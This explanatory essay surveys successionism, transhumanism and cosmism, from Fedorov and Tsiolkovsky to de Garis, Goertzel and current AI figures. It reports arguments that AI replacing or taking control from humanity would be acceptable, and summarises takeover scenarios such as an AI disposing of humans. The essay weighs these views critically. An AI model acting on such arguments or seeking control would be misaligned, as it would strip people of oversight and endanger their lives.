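# Cosmism, transhumanism and the succession of humanity by posthuman intelligence: the case, the objections, and why few people accept it

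## What does it mean for humanity to be succeeded?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or desirable for artificial minds to take over humanity's leading place in the world, even if human beings then died out. It is one of several related ideas about posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive today. Another is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. A third is cosmism, which began in Russia in the late nineteenth century with the hope of defeating death and settling the universe. A few writers on AI have since revived it in a different form.

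In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and enjoy kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, people should let it. The thesis is that minds capable of valuable experience should continue to exist, and that it matters little whether they are human.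 Someone who accepts it could regard the death of the last human as no great loss, provided a worthy successor existed.

### Will happen, would be good, may be done

Arguments about succession often conflate the claims that it will happen, that it would be good, and that it is permissible to bring it about. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes close to asserting all three. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable and encouraged people to think positively about it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that he has said elsewhere that "we should not resist". But he also told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, so even he does not treat inevitability as settling whether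 succession would be good or permissible.

Patel accepted Sutton's whole argument that succession is inevitable but took no comfort from it. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be glad to hand over power on learning that the next generation would be Nazis. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) made the prediction without either of the other claims. The contributor, who had worked on the theory that humanity might lose its power to AI gradually, thought that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and wanted an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

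People can also think succession would be good without predicting that it will happen. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, quotes a 2017 paper by Derek Shiller, who offered a "speculative argument" that people should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller was recommending extinction, which makes sense only if people might not choose it. Torres also cites Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and worried that "AI paranoia" would delay it.

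Whether succession would be good is also a separate question from whether it would be right to bring it about. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the first question evaluative and the second deontic, and notes that many people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed still think it wrong to get there in any way that causes suffering, cuts lives short or violates anyone's autonomy. Similarly, a person could think a world of artificial minds would be better than ours and still deny that any company may impose it.

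Some philosophers have defended the less familiar view that human extinction could be permissible without being good. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns draws on contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that, on this theory, extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now living. If everyone freely decided to have no children, nobody would have a complaint, though the argument doesn't show that a world without people would be good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, saw no obvious harm in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

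Much of the public dispute is about whether people should be allowed to bring about humanity's succession, which a better forecast would not settle. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, replied that people like Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that the law should treat such efforts as crimes.

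### Who takes over, and what humans lose

Sutton's phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" covers two very different futures. In *transformation*, present people or their children become posthuman by enhancement, by merging with machines or by mind uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In *replacement*, separate artificial minds take over and humans dwindle or disappear. Both had supporters over drinks after Faggella's symposium, as Vox describes. A biologist wanted AI to work out the best way of merging with humans and then to direct its own evolution, and ours with it; only a select group of people, he granted, would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. AIs have learned from human text, he said, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. (Hugo de Garis, a former AI researcher,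 expected camps to form around this choice: Cosmists who would build godlike machines, Terrans who would stop them and Cyborgists who would become them.)

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the distinction between the two. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, for any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to cause more such things in turn. DNA is only one way for this to happen. AIs inherit human culture and behaviour, so Hanson counts them as literally our descendants. The category is so wide that by his own account it also includes novels and kicked pebbles, and he has to rank descendants by how many features they inherit and how long their line can last. Calling AIs descendants also does not change what happens to the people alive at the time.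 If uploading works, an upload continues a particular person's life, but a machine that learned from everybody's writing does not.

Successions also differ in how much humans lose. In *control succession*, humans no longer steer the future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having been largely "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals, even in the long periods when people believed that those goals came from God. Control succession would end that. In *experiential succession*, humans no longer exist, and their experience is no longer what gives the world its value. Experiential succession includes control succession, because people who do not exist cannot steer the future, but humans could lose control and still live on for a very long time.

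The two distinctions give four combinations. Torres's 2023 article gives examples of transformation. In one, enhanced people come to run the world while unenhanced "legacy humans" live on beside them, perhaps as dogs now live in our homes. This is transformation with control succession only. In another, genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two, its members connect their brains to computers and stop ageing, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. This is transformation with both control and experiential succession.

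Conn (2017), *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve futures that the physicist Max Tegmark imagined in his book *Life 3.0*, some of which show the difference between losing control and being replaced. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They have lost control but still exist. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and the last people view the machines as proud parents view a gifted child. In "Conquerors", the AI also replaces humans, but it gets rid of them as a nuisance, by a method they do not understand. "Descendants" and "Conquerors" are both replacement with experiential succession, so the four combinations do not capture how the humans went, which most people would care about a great deal.

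Control might also pass to machines without humans being transformed or replaced. Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, separates "true successionism", in which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put their own interests first and conclude that AIs in control would serve them well. He imagines the US presidential election of 2028 with four human politicians and an AI on the ballot. The AI cannot lie, has no wants of its own and is better than its rivals in every measurable way. If voters could later remove it, they would arguably still be in control, so a handover that nobody can reverse is the clearer case of control succession. *Being Against Handoverism* reports Elon Musk's less flattering picture of the result, in which humans become "like pet Labradors". It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company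 Anthropic, called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in reply to critics who had accused him of favouring a handover.

### Ending with successors and ending without them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, calling for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Torres responded by asking what "extinction" meant, and distinguished three kinds:

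- Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction occurs if there are successors but they lack something that they ought to have, such as consciousness.

The genetically engineered species described above would bring terminal extinction without final extinction. So would an AI that killed everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips, a stock example of a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, because the AI would succeed us. The third category covers successors like this, which few people would want. Torres also imagines successors who write poetry, do science and cheer for sports teams just as humans do but feel nothing. Many transhumanists would say that these successors' world has no value and is no better than one without successors.

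People who say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take "humanity" to mean our species, while many futurists include whatever successors we might have, biological or not. On the wider meaning, humanity could continue after *Homo sapiens* vanished. Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. One person may object only to the suffering and early deaths in the process, and so would not object to a painless, voluntary extinction. Another may still object because they also count the absence of all later generations as a loss, perhaps by far the greater one.

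In October 2026 Torres turned to the word "successionism" itself. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term leads readers to think that only people who favour separately built machines expect or want our species to end. Many transhumanists reject that plan, Torres writes, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, and they too expect those posthumans to supplant *Homo sapiens*. Some hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view", on which the old species lives on beside the new one. Torres finds this implausible, since posthumans would have no use for us and we would be consuming resources that they wanted. (Torres's contrasting term, the "replacement view", covers any posthumans who displace our species, including transformed humans, and so is wider than "replacement" as defined above.)

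The complaint is fair as a point about vocabulary. Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist philosopher, has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe, and a reader who knew only about successionism would miss him. The evidence about what transhumanists expect is weaker. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who argues that people must merge with machines to survive, and Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Neither man says in these remarks that the species will or should die out, and Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say so in public. To conclude that humanity would die out, Torres adds an argument about how posthumans would behave, and also claims that transformation is itself a kind of extinction. Torres treats these people as members of one movement,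 which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL after seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism and cosmism. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether that label is informative.

### The moral vocabulary

A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog is one and a thermostat is not. Faggella's image of the torch works only if the AIs that carry the flame are moral patients. If they are not, the result is Torres's world of unfeeling poets. The image also depends on *substrate independence*, the claim that a mind could run on material other than a brain. Hopes for uploading depend on it too. Substrate independence is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if no machine built so far has a mind.

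Philosophers disagree about how much the successors' lives add to the worth of an outcome. On the *total view*, an outcome's worth is the sum of how well life goes for everyone who ever lives. On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and nobody is harmed by never existing. Imagine that everyone now alive will live out a full life whatever happens, and that afterwards there will be either ten billion more humans or a trillion digital minds, all with equally good lives. On the total view, the second future contains a hundred times as much value as the first. On a simple person-affecting view, neither is better, because nobody alive now fares any differently. If the machines had to kill the present generation to get started, their future could still be better on the total view, but not on the person-affecting view. The actual debate involves far larger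 numbers. Torres reports that longtermists, who give the far future great moral weight, have estimated that the Milky Way could support 10<sup>45</sup> digital people per century.

*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The word entered the AI debate through a quarrel between Musk and Page. Musk testified in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page said that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and then called him a "speciesist". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the exchange in 2015, whereas Walter Isaacson's biography, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity,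 dude'*, describes the two men arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as meaning that Musk cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. That is looser than the philosophical definition, which requires species to be the only reason for the difference in weight. Someone who sides with humans because they doubt that the machine feels anything is therefore not a speciesist, since they doubt that it is a moral patient at all. They would be one if they were sure that the machine could suffer as humans do and still gave its suffering less weight only because it was not human.

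## What did the cosmists teach?

The word "cosmism" covers three bodies of thought that have less in common than the name suggests. The Russian cosmists wrote mostly between the 1870s and the 1940s, and hoped to bring all of nature under the control of reason. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the word in the 2000s for his camp of machine-builders. Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher, adopted it in 2009 for a philosophy of life that he hoped would still be useful once superhuman machines arrived.

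The Russian cosmists did not think of themselves as a school. Young (2013), in *Navigating Spaceship Earth*, counts about ten major figures, some religious thinkers and some scientists, and says their common themes became visible only in retrospect. Hagemeister (2012), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, dates the emergence of "Russian cosmism" to the 1970s, decades after its supposed founders had died. A reviewer for Times Higher Education, in *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia*, was surprised that the foreword, introduction and index of Vladimir Vernadsky's *The Biosphere* never mention him as a cosmist. The three best-known Russians disagreed almost completely about what should come after present-day humanity.

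### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), the illegitimate son of a prince, worked for twenty-five years in the library of the Rumiantsev Museum in Moscow. According to Young, he slept on a trunk with a book for a pillow, refused every promotion and gave away most of his salary. Few of the readers he helped knew he had a philosophy. According to e-flux Journal (2018), the first volume of his writings was published after his death in fewer than 500 copies marked "Not For Sale". *What was man created for?* (1990), an English selection, includes a letter in which Leo Tolstoy calls Fedorov's plan "not as crazy as it sounds" but quickly adds that he has never shared it.

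Fedorov taught that humanity should put aside its other work and literally resurrect everyone who had ever died. The bodies of the dead had broken up into particles, some of which lay in the soil while others had drifted off the Earth. Science would have to find these particles and rebuild whole people from them. Sons and daughters would raise their parents, who would raise their own parents, and so on back to Adam and Eve. Fedorov expected people to send expeditions across the cosmos to collect the missing particles, according to The Space Review. Since the Earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived, the resurrected would settle other planets, in new bodies that could survive there. In time people would also learn to take the Earth out of its orbit and steer it like a boat. Fedorov called all this the "common task".

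He was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought Christians had misunderstood their own doctrine by waiting for God to carry it out. According to Dobieszewski, Fedorov used *voskresenie* for the resurrection that God brings about for people, and the similar Russian word *voskreshenie* for the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through people. He thought that if humanity refused the task, God would still raise the dead but save only the elect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* quotes him as preferring "complete and universal salvation" to a heaven from which the righteous watch the eternal torments of sinners.

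Fedorov's moral argument starts from kinship. He held that a loved one can't be replaced the way a citizen, comrade or teammate can, and that a memory of one's father is not one's father. Anyone who really loved the dead would therefore want them back, and would consider pride in one's forefathers a poor substitute for trying to bring them back. Fedorov also rejected immortality for the living alone. *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, a collection of quotations, includes his statement that for the living "immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead".

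This led Fedorov to attack the idea of progress fiercely. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces his attack to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. He saw each generation as living off the dead ones before it and then congratulating itself on being better than they were, which he called "generational egoism". He wrote that progress "is true hell" and that the truly human task was to lead its victims out.

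Fedorov's plan is nearly the reverse of replacing humanity with artificial minds. Defenders of replacement ask older beings to make way for newer ones, and justify this by the better lives the newer ones would have. Fedorov thought that the old making way for the new was the wrong humanity had to put right. In his view, however wise and powerful our descendants became, their first duty would be to bring us back to life. His plan would transform people by giving them new bodies, but it would include everyone, even those who died before it began.

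To rebuild an ancestor, the resurrectors would need a record of how the person's atoms were arranged, and decay destroys most of that record. Collecting the original atoms would not recover it, because atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. One atom may also have belonged to several people, so two ancestors might have an equal claim to it.

Scholars also disagree about cosmism's politics. The philosopher Boris Groys and Hagemeister call these writings "biopolitical utopias" in the subtitle of their German collection. Biopolitics is Michel Foucault's term for power that manages the life of a population in order to protect or improve it. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov goes further and treats Fedorov as, in part, a precursor of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet reject the biopolitical reading, because Fedorov gives no priority to the living and because he saw that schemes for making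 some lives flourish tend to condemn others to death. They are right that Fedorov did not put the living first, but he also made taking part "the duty of all, without exception", and he wanted to remake every human body. Whoever organised such a project would hold enormous power over living people, even if they sincerely meant to serve the dead.

### Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight. He wrote more pages on philosophy than on rockets and aeronautics, and he regarded space travel as a means to the perfection and "eternal bliss" of humanity. Young says that when Tsiolkovsky was sixteen, Fedorov mentored him in the Moscow library, chose his reading and gave him money. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, says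 only that the two might have met, and argues that popular accounts exaggerate how much the Soviet space programme owed to cosmist ideas. Tsiolkovsky's conclusions were very different from Fedorov's.

He summed them up in *The Cosmic Philosophy*, an essay he wrote in May 1935, shortly before his death. A Soviet magazine first printed it in 1981. There are so many stars, he estimated, that at least a million billion billion planets have life as developed as ours. Some of these planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so their inhabitants must have mastered interstellar travel long ago. In his account, they remember the pain of their own evolution and want to spare others the same. So when they find a young world where animals are tearing one another apart, they destroy the animals as painlessly as they can and settle "their perfect breed" there.

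Tsiolkovsky asks whether this is cruel. He answers that without the visitors the torment would continue for millions of years, whereas they can end it in a few years or even days and replace it with happy, intelligent life, which is "millions of times better". He concludes that there is almost no suffering in the universe. Earth, the only inhabited planet anyone has observed, is an exception, which he explains by supposing that advanced civilisations leave a few promising worlds alone in case they produce something better than what already exists. He could have explained any amount of suffering on Earth this way, so the suffering we observe here is no evidence for his theory.

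Tsiolkovsky did not believe in death. As a panpsychist, he thought all matter has some capacity to feel. Hagemeister describes his "atom-spirits", which sleep without dreams in a stone, feel in an animal and become conscious in a highly developed brain. A person is a temporary home for them. At death they scatter and notice nothing, however long they wait, until they wake in another living thing. In a perfected universe, that living thing will almost certainly be happy. On this view, killing an animal does its atoms no harm and probably improves their prospects.

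But Tsiolkovsky admitted that each new life comes without memory of the earlier ones. An animal that dies today does not benefit from the later happiness of its atoms unless it is the same thing as them, and hardly anyone thinks of themselves that way. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, an eager reader of the tracts, complained that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone's wish for individual immortality. Tsiolkovsky also accepted that the dead lose their connection to one another. Considering why people pray to dead relatives for help, he decided that the relatives would have forgotten them and that kinship "has no meaning beyond the grave", whereas Fedorov had built his whole philosophy on the belief that it does.

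Tsiolkovsky also wanted to perfect life on Earth by selecting the best people to reproduce and replacing sex, which he thought humiliating, with artificial fertilisation or virgin birth. Hagemeister quotes the scientific ethics that Tsiolkovsky published in 1930, in which he demanded that no trace of disease, suffering or irrationality remain anywhere in the universe. Humanity was to eliminate many forms of life, including all animals, most plants and people with physical or moral defects. Tsiolkovsky compared this to a gardener destroying "all the useless weeds". According to Alexander Chizhevsky, a younger scientist who recorded his conversations with Tsiolkovsky, the perfected race would eventually shed its bodies and turn into a kind of radiation.

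When Tsiolkovsky's advanced beings visit a planet, they replace its inhabitants completely: the inhabitants die and strangers take their place. On Earth the perfected race would descend from selected humans, so the species would be transformed, while the people who were not selected would disappear. The successors he imagined are living creatures, and he did not foresee thinking machines. But anyone who believes that beings with much better lives may replace beings with worse ones will recognise his reasoning. He followed it further than most people would like, and had no objection in principle to humanity being weeded out. He even asked why the higher planets do not put an end to "our miserable life" here, and his only answer was that the Earth may yet bear good fruit.

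### Vernadsky's noosphere

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist of international standing, is best known for a much more sober idea, the noosphere. *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945) defines the biosphere as the thin layer of the planet in which life exists. For most of the Earth's history living things changed this layer without intending to, for example by producing rocks, but humans have begun to change it by thought and organised work. Vernadsky pointed to industry's billions of tons of iron, to aluminium, which had never before existed on Earth as a pure metal, and to newly bred plants and animals. The noosphere, from the Greek word for mind, is the state of the biosphere once humanity as a whole has become a geological force and sets about rebuilding it "in the interests of freely thinking humanity". The French philosopher Édouard Le Roy had introduced the term in 1927,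 in collaboration with the palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, after accepting Vernadsky's account of the biosphere.

Vernadsky thought that humanity owed this power to its brain, since its physical bulk is very small. To illustrate this, he cited the economist Lujo Brentano's claim that if everyone stood on a square metre each, they would not cover Lake Constance. In fact, the more than two billion people alive in 1943 would have needed about four times the lake's area, but that is still a tiny part of the Earth's surface. He also thought that brains generally grow over the course of evolution, a trend the American geologist James Dana had called "cephalization", and that they never regress. However, many parasites have simpler nervous systems than their ancestors had.

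Although Vernadsky had spiritual interests, he writes in this essay that thought is not a form of energy, and he admits he cannot explain how it changes material things. His evidence is the changes themselves, which anybody can see. Many scientists would now agree that humanity is altering the planet on a geological scale. Readers have sometimes made the noosphere more mystical than it is in this essay. Young, for example, describes it as a sheath of mental energy around the planet, which standard instruments cannot detect.

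Vernadsky's optimism is harder to defend. Writing in the middle of the Second World War, he took comfort in the thought that "our democratic ideals" were in tune with geological processes and the laws of nature. Even if evolution has favoured larger brains for hundreds of millions of years, it does not follow that democracies will win wars. He half admitted this when he said that humanity would have a great future only if it did not use its brain to destroy itself. His noosphere is also not a theory of succession, since it contains no superior species or artificial minds, and human beings gain control over their world.

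### De Garis and the war over artilects

The Russian cosmists asked what humanity should do with the universe, whereas De Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2008), asks whether humanity should build something that might wipe humanity out. He was then directing a project in Xiamen, China, to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks. An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than ours. De Garis thought that whether to build artilects would be the dominant political question of this century, as who should own capital had been for the previous two. Cosmists would be in favour, Terrans would be against, and Cyborgs would add artificial components to their own brains.

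He gives the Cosmists six arguments:

- **The big picture.** People live for about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Beside that, human preoccupations seem "pathetic", and artilects could explore and understand the whole.
- **A scientific religion.** Scientists who have no use for traditional faiths still feel religious impulses, and cosmism could satisfy them.
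- **Building gods.** Humanity's destiny is to be the stepping stone to a higher form of being.
- **Human striving.** Curiosity is in our genes, so people will choose to build artilects.
- **Economic momentum.** Artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and nobody will find it easy to stop.
- **Military momentum.** China and the United States will each be afraid to let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons.

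The last three arguments are predictions. If they are right, somebody will build artilects, but that does not make it a good idea. A Terran could accept all three and become more frightened. Only the first three are reasons to want artilects, and they appeal mainly to awe. Unlike Faggella, de Garis's Cosmists do not appeal to the conscious experiences that the machines might enjoy.

The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to see humans as pests and easily wipe them out. Artilects are too complicated to design, so engineers would probably have to evolve them by trial and error, and nobody could predict how the results would behave. Terrans would also be horrified to see their own children turn into something alien. They would call the Cosmists selfish for gambling with the lives of people who had not agreed to it. This last argument is the best of them, because it requires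 only that artilects might be hostile. Terrans would see little difference between a Cyborg and an artilect, so they would oppose both, and they would have to strike before either became too powerful to fight.

The Cyborgs suggest that everyone could avoid war by becoming an artilect, since there would then be no opposing sides. De Garis thinks this would make matters worse, because seeing more and more Cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and make them attack sooner. He expects the Terrans to assassinate company heads and sabotage robot factories, then stage a coup against a world government and try to exterminate their opponents. The Cosmists, having read the Terrans' arguments, would have their own weapons ready.

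De Garis estimates the number of deaths by extending a curve through the worst wars of the past: about a million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths grew fifty- to a hundredfold in the roughly 130 years between the first and last of these wars. The same growth over the next 130 years gives between 2.5 and 10 billion deaths, which agrees with his forecast of "gigadeath" late in this century. But three of the largest wars are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has come near the Second World War. The upper figure is also roughly the number of people likely to be alive at the time, so deaths could not keep growing at this rate for much longer. His forecast that there will be a war at all depends on his assumptions that nearly everybody will join one of the camps and that neither side will settle for regulation,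 delay or a compromise.

### How much faster than a brain?

De Garis's claim that artilects would be godlike comes from comparing two speeds. He counts about a hundred billion neurons in the brain, each connected to about ten thousand others, and assumes that each connection signals at no more than about ten bits a second:

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second

For the machine he imagines a hand-held object that stores one bit on every atom. It would have about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, roughly the number in twenty grams of carbon. If each could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the total would be:

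10<sup>24</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>39</sup> bits a second

De Garis rounds this up to 10<sup>40</sup>, which makes the machine 10<sup>24</sup> times as fast as a brain. His own figures give 10<sup>23</sup>, though at this scale a factor of ten hardly affects his argument. An artilect the size of an asteroid could hold a trillion times as many atoms, so he puts its speed at 10<sup>52</sup>, or 10<sup>36</sup> times that of a brain.

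The number of neurons is a rough measurement, and the signalling rate is a guess about which part of a brain's activity counts as computing. Nearly all the figures for the machine are extrapolations. De Garis reached one bit per atom by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to about 2020, but no such device had appeared by then. A femtosecond is the time a single atom might take to switch, and he assumes that every atom in the object could switch that fast, simultaneously and continuously, as part of a useful computation.

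Heat is another obstacle. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat, a physical limit known as Landauer's principle. At 10<sup>39</sup> erasures a second, the hand-held machine would give off about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> watts, more than fifteen times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. De Garis knew that ordinary circuits on this scale would explode, so he relied on reversible computing, which in theory avoids the heat by never erasing information. Nobody has built a reversible computer at anything like this scale, so his estimate depends on this invention as well as the atomic memory.

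Even if engineers could build the machine, its speed alone would not make it intelligent. De Garis acknowledged that the supercomputers of 2008 were already close to 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second and were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". In many problems, each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the work, so a machine that tries every possibility could handle only about eighty more choices if it were 10<sup>24</sup> times as fast. A machine also needs good methods, which De Garis expected neuroscience to supply by revealing how brains work. The large language models of the 2020s instead got most of their abilities from training on human writing, on hardware vastly slower than his machine. Artilects may therefore be possible without his hardware. But his ratio of 10<sup>24</sup> compares only how fast a brain and a machine can switch, so it cannot be used to estimate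 how much better the machine would think.

### Goertzel, Prisco and the ten convictions

Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) presents cosmism as a "practical philosophy" for exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. He chose the word for lack of a better one. He was uncomfortable that "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" put humanity at the centre, and he thought transhumanists gave too much attention to near-term improvements such as smart drugs and artificial organs. His main values are joy, growth and choice for all sentient beings, not only humans. Like Tsiolkovsky, he is drawn to panpsychism, and he thinks the universe as a whole may have some kind of awareness.

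The book opens with ten convictions. Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist, had posted the first version on the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers as a statement of its principles, and Goertzel edited and extended it. In brief, they are:

1. Humans will merge with technology. Some will remain human, with many more options than people have now, and others will grow into new forms of intelligence.
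2. We will create sentient AI and mind uploading, and some uploads will choose to merge with one another or with AIs.
3. We will spread to the stars, and meet and merge with other species.
4. We will make virtual worlds in which sentient beings can live.
5. We will learn to engineer spacetime, and develop a scientific "future magic" that nobody can yet imagine.
6. With these powers we will achieve most of what religions have promised, and eventually raise the dead by "copying them to the future".
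7. Intelligent life will become the main influence on the evolution of the cosmos and will steer it.
8. Technology will greatly reduce scarcity, and new kinds of self-regulation will keep the creation of minds from using up the available resources.
9. New ethical systems will emerge, with the spread of joy, growth and freedom among their principles.
10. All this will make life far better for humans and for their creations and successors.

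Prisco added a note explaining that "will" in this list expresses intention, not inevitability: cosmists want to do these things and are confident that they can. This separates him from de Garis's Cosmists, half of whose case is that nobody can stop the artilects. Showing that events are likely to go another way would therefore not refute Prisco's convictions, as it would a forecast. However, some of the convictions don't fit this reading. However determined people are, they cannot find other species among the stars if there are none, and they can intend to make life better and fail.

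The first conviction also allows for people who reject the change. In a chapter on whether cosmism advocates human extinction, Goertzel says that it does not. Abolishing humans by force would violate the value of choice, and he wants people to transform themselves voluntarily. "Legacy humans" who decline may stay as they are so long as they do not reduce the joy, growth and choice of others. But he says that a cosmist who had to choose between a static, depressing, fascist world of humans and a joyful, free and growing world without them should obviously choose the second. In his view, humans matter as sentient beings but are not "uniquely important", and if humanity's survival violently contradicted higher values, those values would take priority.

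This example is too easy, because many people who are fond of humanity would hesitate to save a miserable tyranny. A harder case would be a choice between a free and happy human world and a somewhat happier one without humans. Goertzel's principles again seem to favour the world without humans, unless the value of choice protects the people who would have to disappear, and he does not say how much weight choice has. He thinks such dilemmas are very unlikely, because humans will be too weak beside transhuman minds to get in the way of anyone's joy. But that weakness would also leave humans vulnerable, and Goertzel says a permanent guarantee of their welfare will be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a gradual, peaceful ascent for those who want to go beyond the human condition, but this offers little reassurance to people who want to remain human.

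### Where the cosmisms agree and conflict

Goertzel believed that people who used the word "cosmism" in different senses were "all pushing in the same general direction". He was partly right, since all of them saw the present human condition as a stage and wanted mind to direct nature in place of blind evolution. Most of them also expected science to take on the role of religion. Fedorov wanted science to carry out the resurrection, Tsiolkovsky wrote of a "scientific faith", and de Garis's Cosmists would worship the machines they built.

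The cosmists had very different ideas about who would benefit. De Garis's Cosmists use the size of the universe to make human concerns look small, and he gives them no plans for the dead and few for the living. Fedorov saw the same universe as a place for everyone's resurrected ancestors to live. He wanted to bring particular people back as themselves. So, in principle, do Goertzel and Prisco, although they would copy the dead rather than reassemble them as Fedorov proposed. Tsiolkovsky was content for a dead person's atoms to live on in someone else.

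The cosmists disagree just as sharply about force. Tsiolkovsky's doctrine calls for clearing whole planets of imperfect life, which is incompatible with Goertzel's rule that no one may force transformation on the unwilling. Goertzel took his account of Tsiolkovsky from a Wikipedia passage that mentions the perfection of humanity, immortality and "radiant mankind" but not the clearing of planets, and he found that account broadly in harmony with his own views. De Garis expected both sides to kill for their beliefs, while Goertzel thought that fighting the "enemies" of cosmism was probably a poor way to achieve its goals. Cosmists therefore differ on whether they want human beings to survive and whether human beings may refuse to change.

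The three modern writers were less settled in their views than the word "manifesto" suggests. In the 2008 paper, de Garis called himself "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects might become and horrified by the war he foresaw. When he invited audiences to vote on the matter, they split about evenly. Goertzel warned readers in 2010 that he might no longer agree with everything in his book within a decade, a year or even a month. These statements are eighteen and sixteen years old, so they are better evidence of what the two men taught than of what they believe at the end of 2026.

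By 2015 Prisco had moved closer to religion. In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, the summary of a talk he gave in New York that October, he presents the work of the Turing Church, a group concerned with imaginative science, technology and spirituality. The group teaches that civilisations among the stars may already be advanced enough to influence events here and now and bring back the dead, and that our distant, post-biological descendants might join them. Tsiolkovsky had also believed that higher beings watch over us and send signs, and he claimed to have seen such signs. But he thought these beings destroyed the lesser creatures they found, whereas Prisco hoped the higher beings he described would make love and compassion fundamental forces of the universe.

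## Who has argued that machines should succeed us?

None of the Russian cosmists expected machines to succeed humanity. That idea came from a separate line of writers, and an early version appeared in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

### Butler's letter to the editor

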